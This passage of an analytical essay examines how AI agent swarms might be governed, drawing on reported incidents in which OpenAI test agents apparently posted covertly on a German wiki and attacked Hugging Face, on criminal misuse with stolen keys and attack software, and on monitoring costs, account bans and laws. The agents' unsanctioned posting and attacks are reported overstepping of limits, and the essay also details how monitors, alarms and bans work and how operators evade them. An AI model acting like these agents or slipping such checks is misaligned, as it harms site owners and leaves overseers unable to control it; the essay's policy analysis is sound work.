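The deliberate attacks came from separate sources, so arresting the activist would not have stopped the group in China or the criminals who went after AI companies. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Many of their owners probably never ran a swarm, and one person can hold several accounts, but a government could hardly assign an inspector to each owner. The sources of deliberate misuse are therefore already fairly diffuse. However, the models still come from very few sellers, and Anthropic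 could act against all 832 accounts because they were using its models.

Hugging Face bore most of the harm from OpenAI's tests. Data theft affects far more people, since a single company may hold records on millions. The ShinyHunters affiliates got into one airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and a break-in at one software company gave them data from thousands of its customer organisations. Only a few people were behind each of these thefts, but the effects were diffuse.

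These findings depend on which operators people have looked at. Researchers could connect the wiki posts to OpenAI partly because about half the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher". The German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller then gave the wiki data to his own agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. This method works well for finding more traces of the same swarm but poorly for finding other swarms, because agents with ordinary names, posting somewhere private, would have left the volunteers nothing to search for. Axios reports that most of the newly found sites held only a handful of posts, and that the volunteers hadn't traced most of them to any company.

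Evidence on criminal cases is incomplete because Anthropic can monitor people who use Claude, but not people who run an open-weight model on their own chips. Others can study such attacks from the victims' side, as Microsoft did with part of a Russian espionage campaign in Anthropic's report, but they may not be able to tell how many agents took part. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such operations are.

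The public record also depends on how much access companies give investigators. A laboratory that invites nobody in will have a cleaner record than OpenAI, regardless of what its agents have done. Even OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to roughly the week of the break-in, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they examine for future access. METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

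These gaps mostly hide operators, so there are probably more sources than the record shows, and OpenAI's share of the accidents is probably lower, though nobody can say by how much.

### People's time

A swarm can produce far more work than anyone can read. METR's investigation had three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing. If all 1,200 agents in the swarm had worked for four days at $7 an hour, their work would have cost about $800,000, twice the computing cost of examining part of it.

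Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That seems right if someone has to follow each step, but too low if the agents' work is easy to test. Even a much higher limit would be far below 10,000 agents.

Cheaper computing barely helps operators who have people check every attempt, but operators who skip the checks can use every price cut to add agents. The criminals in Anthropic's report still had to pick targets and sell what they stole, which limits how many victims each can exploit. Better models could take over some of that work, but lower prices alone won't reduce it.

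### Monitoring

Software can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the widely reported figure that monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference monitored, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. Simple detectors check every token that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

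If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, monitoring a $6.5 million run would cost $1.3 million. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, the run would cost $65,000 and the monitoring $13,000. Automated monitoring gets cheaper as the agents do, so a company that can afford a swarm can nearly always afford to monitor it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge its customers for the extra computing.

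The staff who answer the alarms don't get cheaper when computing does. If a monitor raises one false alarm for every 10,000 agent-hours and a person needs half an hour to rule each one out, a swarm of 10,000 agents would produce one false alarm an hour and take up half of one person's time. After a hundredfold fall in prices, the same money would buy a million agents, and their false alarms would keep 50 people busy around the clock. The company would need a more accurate monitor, more staff or fewer agents. It also needs people who act on a warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June.

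Monitoring restrains only operators who choose to use it. A fraudster with an open-weight model has no reason to spend the extra 20%, so only people who are trying to avoid harm pay for it.

### Closing accounts and deleting posts

Anthropic banned accounts connected with the operations in its report. A ban can end a campaign quickly, but only after the company notices it. The activist operated for a month, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Criminals have good reason to steal keys even when computing is cheap, because a seller who investigates will find the rightful owner's name.

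This is probably the non-cost limit that weakens most as prices fall, because cheap runs are harder to notice on a stolen account and models that people can run at home become able to do more jobs. Anthropic reports that several operators already use free attack software such as PentAGI, which can organise agents running on any model.

Websites have their own rules, but somebody has to enforce them. If the 18,000 messages on DseWiki averaged 500 tokens, writing them would cost about $90 at the price of GPT-6 Sol and less than $5 at the price of Luna. Removing them took the moderator tens of hours. Cheaper agents make this imbalance worse wherever people moderate by hand, while a large platform can use its own agents. Nolan reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably shut the agents down.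 OpenAI could do this because it controlled all of them.

### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, and it places its strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million threshold. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators who set such thresholds assume that the danger comes from a few rich companies.

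That assumption has held up well so far for accidents in testing, but the laws may not cover them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover events like the ones on the wiki and at Hugging Face. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but wouldn't say when. OpenAI concedes that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such events, and it has promised a framework, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Johnston would rather expand the law than rely on a voluntary framework.

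Legislators could close that gap with an amendment. A harder objection to answer is that these laws apply to the companies that develop models, not to the people who run swarms. The French-speaking activist had no revenue to measure and had not trained a model. A law for large developers can still reach such a person indirectly by making Anthropic or OpenAI monitor their customers, but not if the person runs the model on their own computer. As prices fall and open-weight models improve, more operators will be beyond the law's reach.

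### A ban on large swarms

Davenport would outlaw large swarms. The proposal rests on the idea that agents are safe only while a person can follow what they do, and METR's trouble with its transcripts is good evidence that nobody could follow 1,200. Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that shared resources are easiest to govern when people can see what everyone is doing. The DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor one another, but admit that how to do this is unsolved. Davenport wants people to do the monitoring, which requires keeping swarms small.

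OpenAI never meant to run a swarm in July. It started thousands of separate agents, which became a swarm when they began to communicate. A ban on groups that share a goal would not have applied until after the harm had begun. A ban on running more than a certain number of agents at once, shared goal or not, would have prevented the attack, but it would also have ruled out the Navier–Stokes proof and would shut down every company that serves thousands of customers. The Chinese-speaking group could still have run its 13 collection agents as one group of six and one of seven.

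A cap on how much computing each run can use would be easier to accept. Dave Feineman, a reader who commented on Davenport's essay, points out that AI developers seem to set no limit on tokens or computing that would stop a runaway test. The cap would have to be in tokens or agent-hours, since a limit in dollars allows more agents every time prices fall. It would help only with accidents, because criminals can choose not to set one.

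### Safety in the places where agents meet

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Oxford researcher Ben Bariach and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute address a different problem, that well-behaved agents may lose out to those that ignore the rules. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains heed the next warning. They conclude that training each model to behave well isn't enough, and that developers and governments should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact, so that the system can withstand some bad actors.

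Of the three remedies, theirs depends least on how many operators there are. A website that limits how fast anyone can post is protected whether one operator runs 10,000 agents or a thousand operators run ten each. The Hugging Face attack also supports their claim that groups can behave in ways that tests of single agents would miss, since an agent working alone can't sacrifice its own score to help others.

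The limits on swarms depend heavily on who controls the place where the agents meet. OpenAI controlled its own test systems, so it was able to rebuild them after July with stricter isolation and fewer shared services. No one has that control over the open web. Bariach and Law note that agents have nothing like the reputations, norms and laws that restrain people, and someone would have to create and enforce substitutes across millions of sites with different owners. Large platforms could pay for that, but DseWiki had only one moderator, who had a few minutes to spare each evening.
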